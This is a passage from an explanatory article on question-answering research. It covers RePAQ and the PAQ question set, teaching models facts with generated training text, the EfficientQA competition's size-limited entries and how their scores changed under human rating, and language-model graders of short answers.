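| System | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
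| BART, trained on Natural Questions | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| BART, trained on Natural Questions and PAQ | 52.8 | 24.4 | 9.4 |
| The same model after more training on Natural Questions | 69.8 | 22.2 | 7.5 |
| RePAQ, retriever only | 65.4 | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| RePAQ with reranker | 73.5 | 39.7 | 26.0 |

In the no-overlap group, RePAQ scores 26.0%, slightly above RAG's 24.8% but well below FiD's 34.5%. RePAQ's correct answers in this group must come from the generated questions.

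The pipeline generated those questions from Wikipedia, without access to the test set. A passage about a comic strip is likely to produce the question of who created it, and someone searching Google may well ask the same thing. Storing such questions in advance should help as much with new questions from similar users as with the test, whereas a leaked copy of the test would help only with the test.

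PAQ isn't completely separate from the benchmark, because the benchmark's training questions shaped the pipeline. If the generator had memorised a training question, it might reproduce it when given the right passage. Oğuz, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-matched Pre-training Tasks for Dense Retrieval*, warn that PAQ may contain many Natural Questions training questions verbatim. About a third of the Natural Questions test questions paraphrase a training question, so memorisation could also explain some of the 9% of test questions that appear word for word in PAQ.

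That explanation is much weaker for the no-overlap score, since the answers in that group don't occur in the Natural Questions training set. A few may occur in the TriviaQA training set, which the generator also learned from. The pipeline had also learned what Google users tend to ask about, so the score shows that it could anticipate new questions from a familiar source, but is weaker evidence that it could anticipate questions from elsewhere.

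Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped the questions by what was new in them. On Natural Questions, RePAQ scored 34.2% on new combinations of familiar parts, compared with 30.4% for RAG, and was about level with RAG on new entities. They concluded that generating, storing and retrieving questions is "a valid path" to generalisation. Their TriviaQA results are less encouraging. RePAQ scored 89.1% on repeated questions but only 38.4% on those with new entities, where FiD scored 66.2%.

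Many of RePAQ's failures come from gaps in its store of questions and answers. For 32% of the Natural Questions test questions, none of the 50 best matches had the correct answer. When asked for the name of a group of llamas, RePAQ retrieved questions about the llama's scientific name and about llama figures in Chile's Azapa Valley. An open-book model could have looked for a passage that mentions a herd, but RePAQ can only return answers prepared in advance.

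### Storing the same facts in a model's parameters

Lewis and colleagues also trained BART, a closed-book model, on PAQ. Its score rose from 26.5% to 32.7% on Natural Questions and from 26.7% to 33.2% on TriviaQA. The abstract gives the improvement as 5%, which is slightly too low. BART still scored 15 points lower than RePAQ on Natural Questions, although both used the same generated pairs.

Training on PAQ raised BART's no-overlap score from 0.8% to 9.4%, so the model had learned some new facts. The final round of training on Natural Questions then added 4.5 points to the total score, all from repeated questions. The score on those rose by 17 points, while the scores on both groups of new questions fell.

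BART may have been too small, with about 400 million parameters, or roughly six for each question-answer pair in PAQ. Later experiments with larger models suggest that the form of the training text also makes a big difference.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, tried to teach the contents of a set of Wikipedia articles to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it without the articles on SimpleWikiQA, a set of 3,449 obscure factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. In Active Reading, a language model reads an article, suggests ways to study it (such as making a timeline or linking a fact to related ones), and then carries out each suggestion to produce new training text. The team compared this with simpler methods, using about 4 billion words of generated text for each:

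| Training text | SimpleWikiQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| The original articles, repeated | 15.9 |
| Paraphrases of the articles | 25.7 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9 |
| Active Reading | 66.3 |

The untrained model scored 65.9% when it received the relevant article with each question, so Active Reading did about as well as letting the same model consult the source. A larger model with 70 billion parameters scored 90.6% with the article, so there is still plenty of room for improvement. The best version of Active Reading gave the model a hint about the test by asking it to prepare for a trivia competition. Without the hint, Active Reading scored 63.3%, still far above the score for synthetic questions.

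On a sample of 100 test questions, synthetic questions covered slightly more of the answers than the other methods did, so missing answers don't explain why they fell behind. RePAQ's success depends mostly on having the right pair in its store, but a model can train on a fact and still fail to recall it. Lin and colleagues think Active Reading works better because its text is more varied. They showed that the text was more varied, but they didn't test the explanation by changing only the variety.

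The method's score on SimpleWikiQA, which draws on about 0.1% of Wikipedia, fell substantially when the team trained on 16 times as many articles. Increasing the learning rate and the amount of ordinary pre-training text reversed the loss. The team then trained a model, WikiExpert, on a trillion tokens of text generated from all of Wikipedia. It scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA benchmark, up from 7.3%, but improved only from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions.

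Synthetic questions may be worth trying again. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model generate its own training text about 265 long documents, mostly fiction. The model learned more from questions and answers than from Active Reading, the reverse of Meta's result. The researchers suspect the explanations in the answers made the difference, since training on short answers alone, like those in PAQ, worked poorly.

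Han and colleagues got the best results by mixing questions with Active Reading documents. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, the mixture reached 67.0% on multiple-choice questions about the documents, compared with about 65% for retrieving passages. Questions about unrelated medical records also improved training on the stories, which suggests that question-answer pairs teach a model both facts and how to recall them. But the collection was small compared with Wikipedia, so the result doesn't show that a model could absorb everything in PAQ.

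### Other uses of PAQ

Other researchers have found uses for PAQ besides storing it in a model or answering directly from it. *QA Is the New KR* (2022) turned question-answer pairs into a linked database of facts, and *SEMQA* (2023) searched PAQ for questions with several valid answers. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023) describes a successor to PAQ. By that paper's count, PAQ was generated from only 9.1 million Wikipedia passages. The successor uses all 21 million, because many ambiguous questions involve less popular subjects that PAQ's passage selection could miss.

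Chen and colleagues combined 30 million PAQ pairs with 30 million of their own in a system called QAMAT. It reads several retrieved pairs and writes an answer, so it isn't limited to stored answers. QAMAT scored 45.5% on Natural Questions, a little below RePAQ, but beat RePAQ on TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Another version searches twice and can use the first result to guide the second search. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from two passages, this version scored 57.6 on a measure that gives partial credit, compared with 47.8 for RePAQ.

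Researchers can also use PAQ to train the passage retrievers that it was meant to replace. Oğuz and colleagues trained a retriever to find the passage from which each PAQ question came, then trained it further on Natural Questions. The retriever ranked a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 81.6% of test questions, up from 78.4% without PAQ. It also improved on MS MARCO, a benchmark of queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine, so the benefit extended beyond the questions used to train PAQ's generator.

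## What did the EfficientQA competition show about small systems and about scoring?

In late 2020 the London group entered small versions of RePAQ in EfficientQA, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that Google organised with Princeton University and the University of Washington. Choi and Kwiatkowski (2020), in *Presenting a Challenge and Workshop in Efficient Open-Domain Question Answering*, explain that researchers disagreed about whether a system should store its knowledge in readable text or in the parameters of a neural network. The organisers let contestants store knowledge in any form but limited the number of bytes they could use.

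The London group competed, and its members, like those of the other leading teams, also co-wrote the organisers' report, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021).

### The rules

The competition had four tracks. Three were for the most accurate system, one with no size limit, one for systems under 6 GiB, and one for systems under 500 MiB (a MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte, and a GiB is 1,024 MiB). The fourth was for the smallest system that could answer at least 25% of the questions correctly.

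EfficientQA's *Task Definition, Data, and Evaluation* defines a system's size as the storage needed for its whole disk image, including code, software libraries, model parameters and data. The organisers ran the size-limited systems without internet access. In *Designing a Minimal Retrieve-and-Read System for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Yang and Seo (2021) describe the entry from NAVER, a South Korean internet company. Their standard software took up 1.27 GB before they added any knowledge, more than twice the 500 MiB limit. They reduced it to 130 MB.

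The test set had 1,800 new questions that people had typed into Google. The organisers built it the same way as Natural Questions, but annotators labelled it slightly later, in early 2019. Each question had reference answers from five annotators. Contestants in the size-limited tracks never saw the test questions, while those in the unrestricted track received the questions without answers and had 48 hours to respond. Eighteen teams made 39 submissions.

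### How small could an accurate system be?

These are some of the sizes and exact match scores on EfficientQA's *unrestricted leaderboard*, which also lists the entries from the other tracks:

| System | Where it keeps its knowledge | Size | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft UnitedQA | Passages | No limit | 54.00 |
| FAIR Paris and London | Passages | 5.85 GiB | 53.33 |
| T5-XL, organisers' baseline | Parameters | 5.65 GiB | 27.89 |
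| T5-small, organisers' baseline | Parameters | 487 MiB | 17.61 |
| NAVER | Passages | 485 MiB | 32.06 |
| UCL and Facebook, larger | Question-answer pairs | 336 MiB | 33.44 |
| UCL and Facebook, smaller | Question-answer pairs | 29 MiB | 26.78 |

The larger UCL and Facebook system stored 2.3 million generated pairs, about 4% as many as PAQ, along with the Natural Questions pairs and the competition's development set. It searched them using TF-IDF and vectors, and a reranker chose among the ten best matches. The smaller system had only 40,000 generated pairs, searched with TF-IDF alone, and used a smaller reranker.

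The smaller system scored about one point less than T5-XL, a closed-book model with 3 billion parameters that was nearly 200 times as large. It also won its track by a wide margin. Among other teams' entries with a listed size, the smallest to reach 25% was NAVER's, at 485 MiB. The London group had trimmed its system almost to the 25% threshold. A version less than 1 MiB smaller scored 24.83% and did not qualify.

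With more space, passages did much better. The 6 GiB entry from Facebook's Paris and London laboratories used a version of FiD and came within 12 questions of the unrestricted winner. Izacard, Petroni and colleagues (2020), in *A Memory Efficient Baseline for Open Domain Question Answering*, describe how the team compressed this kind of system. Most of the space went on the vectors used to search Wikipedia. Each vector had 768 numbers of 32 bits. The researchers trained the retriever to use 256 numbers instead, divided these into groups of four, and replaced each group with a one-byte code for the closest of 256 typical groups. That works out at two bits per number, so each vector became 48 times smaller:

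$$\frac{768 \times 32}{256 \times 2} = 48$$

For the competition, the team also dropped about a quarter of the 26 million passages, using a classifier based only on article titles and categories. It compressed the remaining text and stored the model's parameters at half the usual precision. In Izacard and colleagues' tests, similar steps reduced a system from 81 GB to 5.1 GB, while its Natural Questions score fell only from 54.7% to 53.6%.

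NAVER had to cut much more to fit under 500 MiB. Yang and Seo started with DPR, which took up 77.5 GB, and kept only 1.2 million of its 21 million passages. This saved 70.5 GB and lowered the score on the development set by 2.7 points. They also trained a single small model to both search and read. The final system scored 34.3% on the development set, compared with 36.8% for the original.

### What exact match missed

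The organisers knew that five reference answers would not cover every valid response, so they had three people rate each answer from the leading systems. The raters first worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and decided whether it was ambiguous. They then marked the answer "definitely correct", "possibly correct" (right under some interpretation of the question) or "definitely incorrect". An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two raters chose that label, and as possibly correct if at least two chose either "definitely correct" or "possibly correct".

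| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | Possibly correct | Definitely correct, unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft UnitedQA | 54.00 | 65.80 | 78.12 | 78.24 |
| Facebook Hybrid | 53.89 | 67.38 | 79.88 | 82.65 |
| FAIR Paris and London | 53.33 | 65.18 | 76.09 | 79.12 |
| UCL and Facebook, larger | 33.44 | 39.40 | 47.37 | 42.06 |
| NAVER | 32.06 | 42.23 | 54.95 | 49.71 |
| UCL and Facebook, smaller | 26.78 | 32.45 | 41.21 | 28.53 |

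Min and colleagues examined 50 questions for which raters had accepted an answer as definitely correct although it failed exact match. In 60% of cases the answer meant the same as the reference, such as "around 930 BCE" instead of "about 930 BCE". In 14% the answer was either more specific or less specific than the reference, such as the state of Rhode Island instead of the city of Pawtucket. The reference was wrong in 2%.

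Another 20% involved an ambiguous reference to a person, thing or event. "Gold woman in guardians of the galaxy 2" could refer to the character, Ayesha, or to Elizabeth Debicki, who plays her. Possibly correct answers often depended on the date. The raters were told to assume someone could have asked the question at any time since the web began, so several answers to "who won the last season of bake-off" could be acceptable.

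Human rating is also imperfect because raters disagree. Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct, but only 61.3% of the time on whether a question was ambiguous. For example, all three raters called a question about who has the most Super Bowl rings ambiguous, but each gave a different rating to "Pittsburgh Steelers", the right answer if the question is about teams.

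### Who won the 500 MiB track?

The UCL and Facebook system won on exact match by 25 questions out of 1,800, but NAVER won on human rating. The human ratings are consistent with a total of 1,769 questions, of which raters judged NAVER definitely correct on 747 and the UCL and Facebook system on 697. In a sample of 100 development questions, exactly one of the two systems was right on 33. If they disagreed about as often on the test, a 25-question lead could easily be due to chance. NAVER's 50-question lead is stronger evidence, though it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

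Lewis and colleagues write in the PAQ paper that versions of RePAQ won two of the four tracks, which is true by exact match. But the competition's rules called for re-ranking the winners by human ratings, and by those ratings NAVER won the 500 MiB track. The London group clearly won the smallest-system track.

It is less clear what the reversal implies about storing pairs rather than passages. Exact match may favour stored pairs, because many of the UCL and Facebook system's answers came from the Natural Questions training set and followed the same conventions as the test answers. NAVER's system copied its answers from Wikipedia and might include an extra word. But if stored pairs had a general advantage, exact match should have underrated the other passage readers about as much as it underrated NAVER's. Their exact match scores were 80% to 82% of their "definitely correct" scores, close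 to the 83% and 85% for the two UCL and Facebook systems. NAVER's figure was 76%, so the cause may be specific to its system.

The unambiguous questions are better evidence of a real difference in accuracy. Min and colleagues counted a question as unambiguous if at least three of the five annotators gave a short answer and no rater called it ambiguous. On these questions, NAVER's lead grew from 2.8 points to 7.7, so its lead did not come from raters being generous about vague questions. The size of this group is uncertain, because the report gives it as 51.5% of the test, but the published percentages fit a group of only 340 questions, about a fifth of those rated.

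The two systems also failed in different ways. Of the 100 development questions, the UCL and Facebook system got 50 wrong, and in 47 of those it had retrieved the wrong question. For example, when asked how much the film *Bohemian Rhapsody* cost to make, it found a question about how much money a film called *Rhapsody* made. NAVER's system got 37 wrong, but only three of those because the answer was missing from its reduced Wikipedia. The systems probably differed because one passage can answer many questions that nobody prepared in advance, while a stored question-answer pair answers only one.

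The competition did not test that explanation directly, because the systems also used different language models and different amounts of space. The UCL and Facebook system left about a third of the allowed 500 MiB unused. A 1.16 GiB version scored 39.11% on exact match, so a larger version within the limit might have matched NAVER's.

### What a hidden test set fixes

Keeping the test set hidden prevented contestants from storing its answers or tuning their systems to it, but its questions could still overlap with the training data. The new questions came from the same kind of Google searches as Natural Questions, where Lewis and colleagues found that about a third of test questions paraphrase a training question. Min and colleagues did not report the overlap for the new test, but there is little reason to expect it to be much lower.

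Repeated questions could account for much of the smallest system's success. The Natural Questions training and development sets contain about 88,000 pairs. If the system kept all of them, as the report's description implies, they made up about two-thirds of its store. Its score of 26.78% is also almost the same as the 26.7% that the dense nearest-neighbour model achieved on the original Natural Questions test without any generated pairs, though the comparison is rough because the tests and search methods were different.

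### How researchers grade short answers now

Researchers now often use a language model to compare each answer with the reference. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) tested three such graders, and all three agreed with human judgments more closely than exact match did. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1,000-question benchmark from Google on which a language model marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three grades.

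Haas and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the grader by having it grade the same answers ten times and examining the cases where its grades varied most. It was inconsistent about approximate numbers, extra information and partial refusals to answer. For numerical questions, they replaced the single reference answer with an acceptable range. This change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4, on a scale that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on the questions attempted.

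A language model used as a grader can recognise a paraphrase, but it may still reject a correct answer that is missing from the references. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured this using answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, after human annotators had checked the answers against the facts. The most accurate grader that saw only the references gave correct answers about 80% of the credit they deserved and gave incorrect answers very little. A grader that could also use evidence from Wikipedia gave correct answers 92% of the credit they deserved, but it also gave incorrect answers more credit.

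Grading errors can also distort selective question answering. In a pilot with 141 answers from two language models, exact match marked 48 of the 115 correct answers as wrong. Feng and colleagues used exact match to choose how to adjust the models' stated confidence. At a confidence threshold of 80%, these adjustments withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than the models' original confidence did, but only 8 more wrong ones. When they repeated the study with new questions, the harm was smaller and could have been due to chance.

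Ambiguous questions need different grading rules because more than one answer may be valid. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives its grader separate instructions for questions that have one answer, have several answers or are ambiguous. The grader agreed with a human annotator in at least 98% of cases for each type. But the annotator followed the same instructions, so the agreement doesn't show that the person asking an ambiguous question would have accepted the answer.
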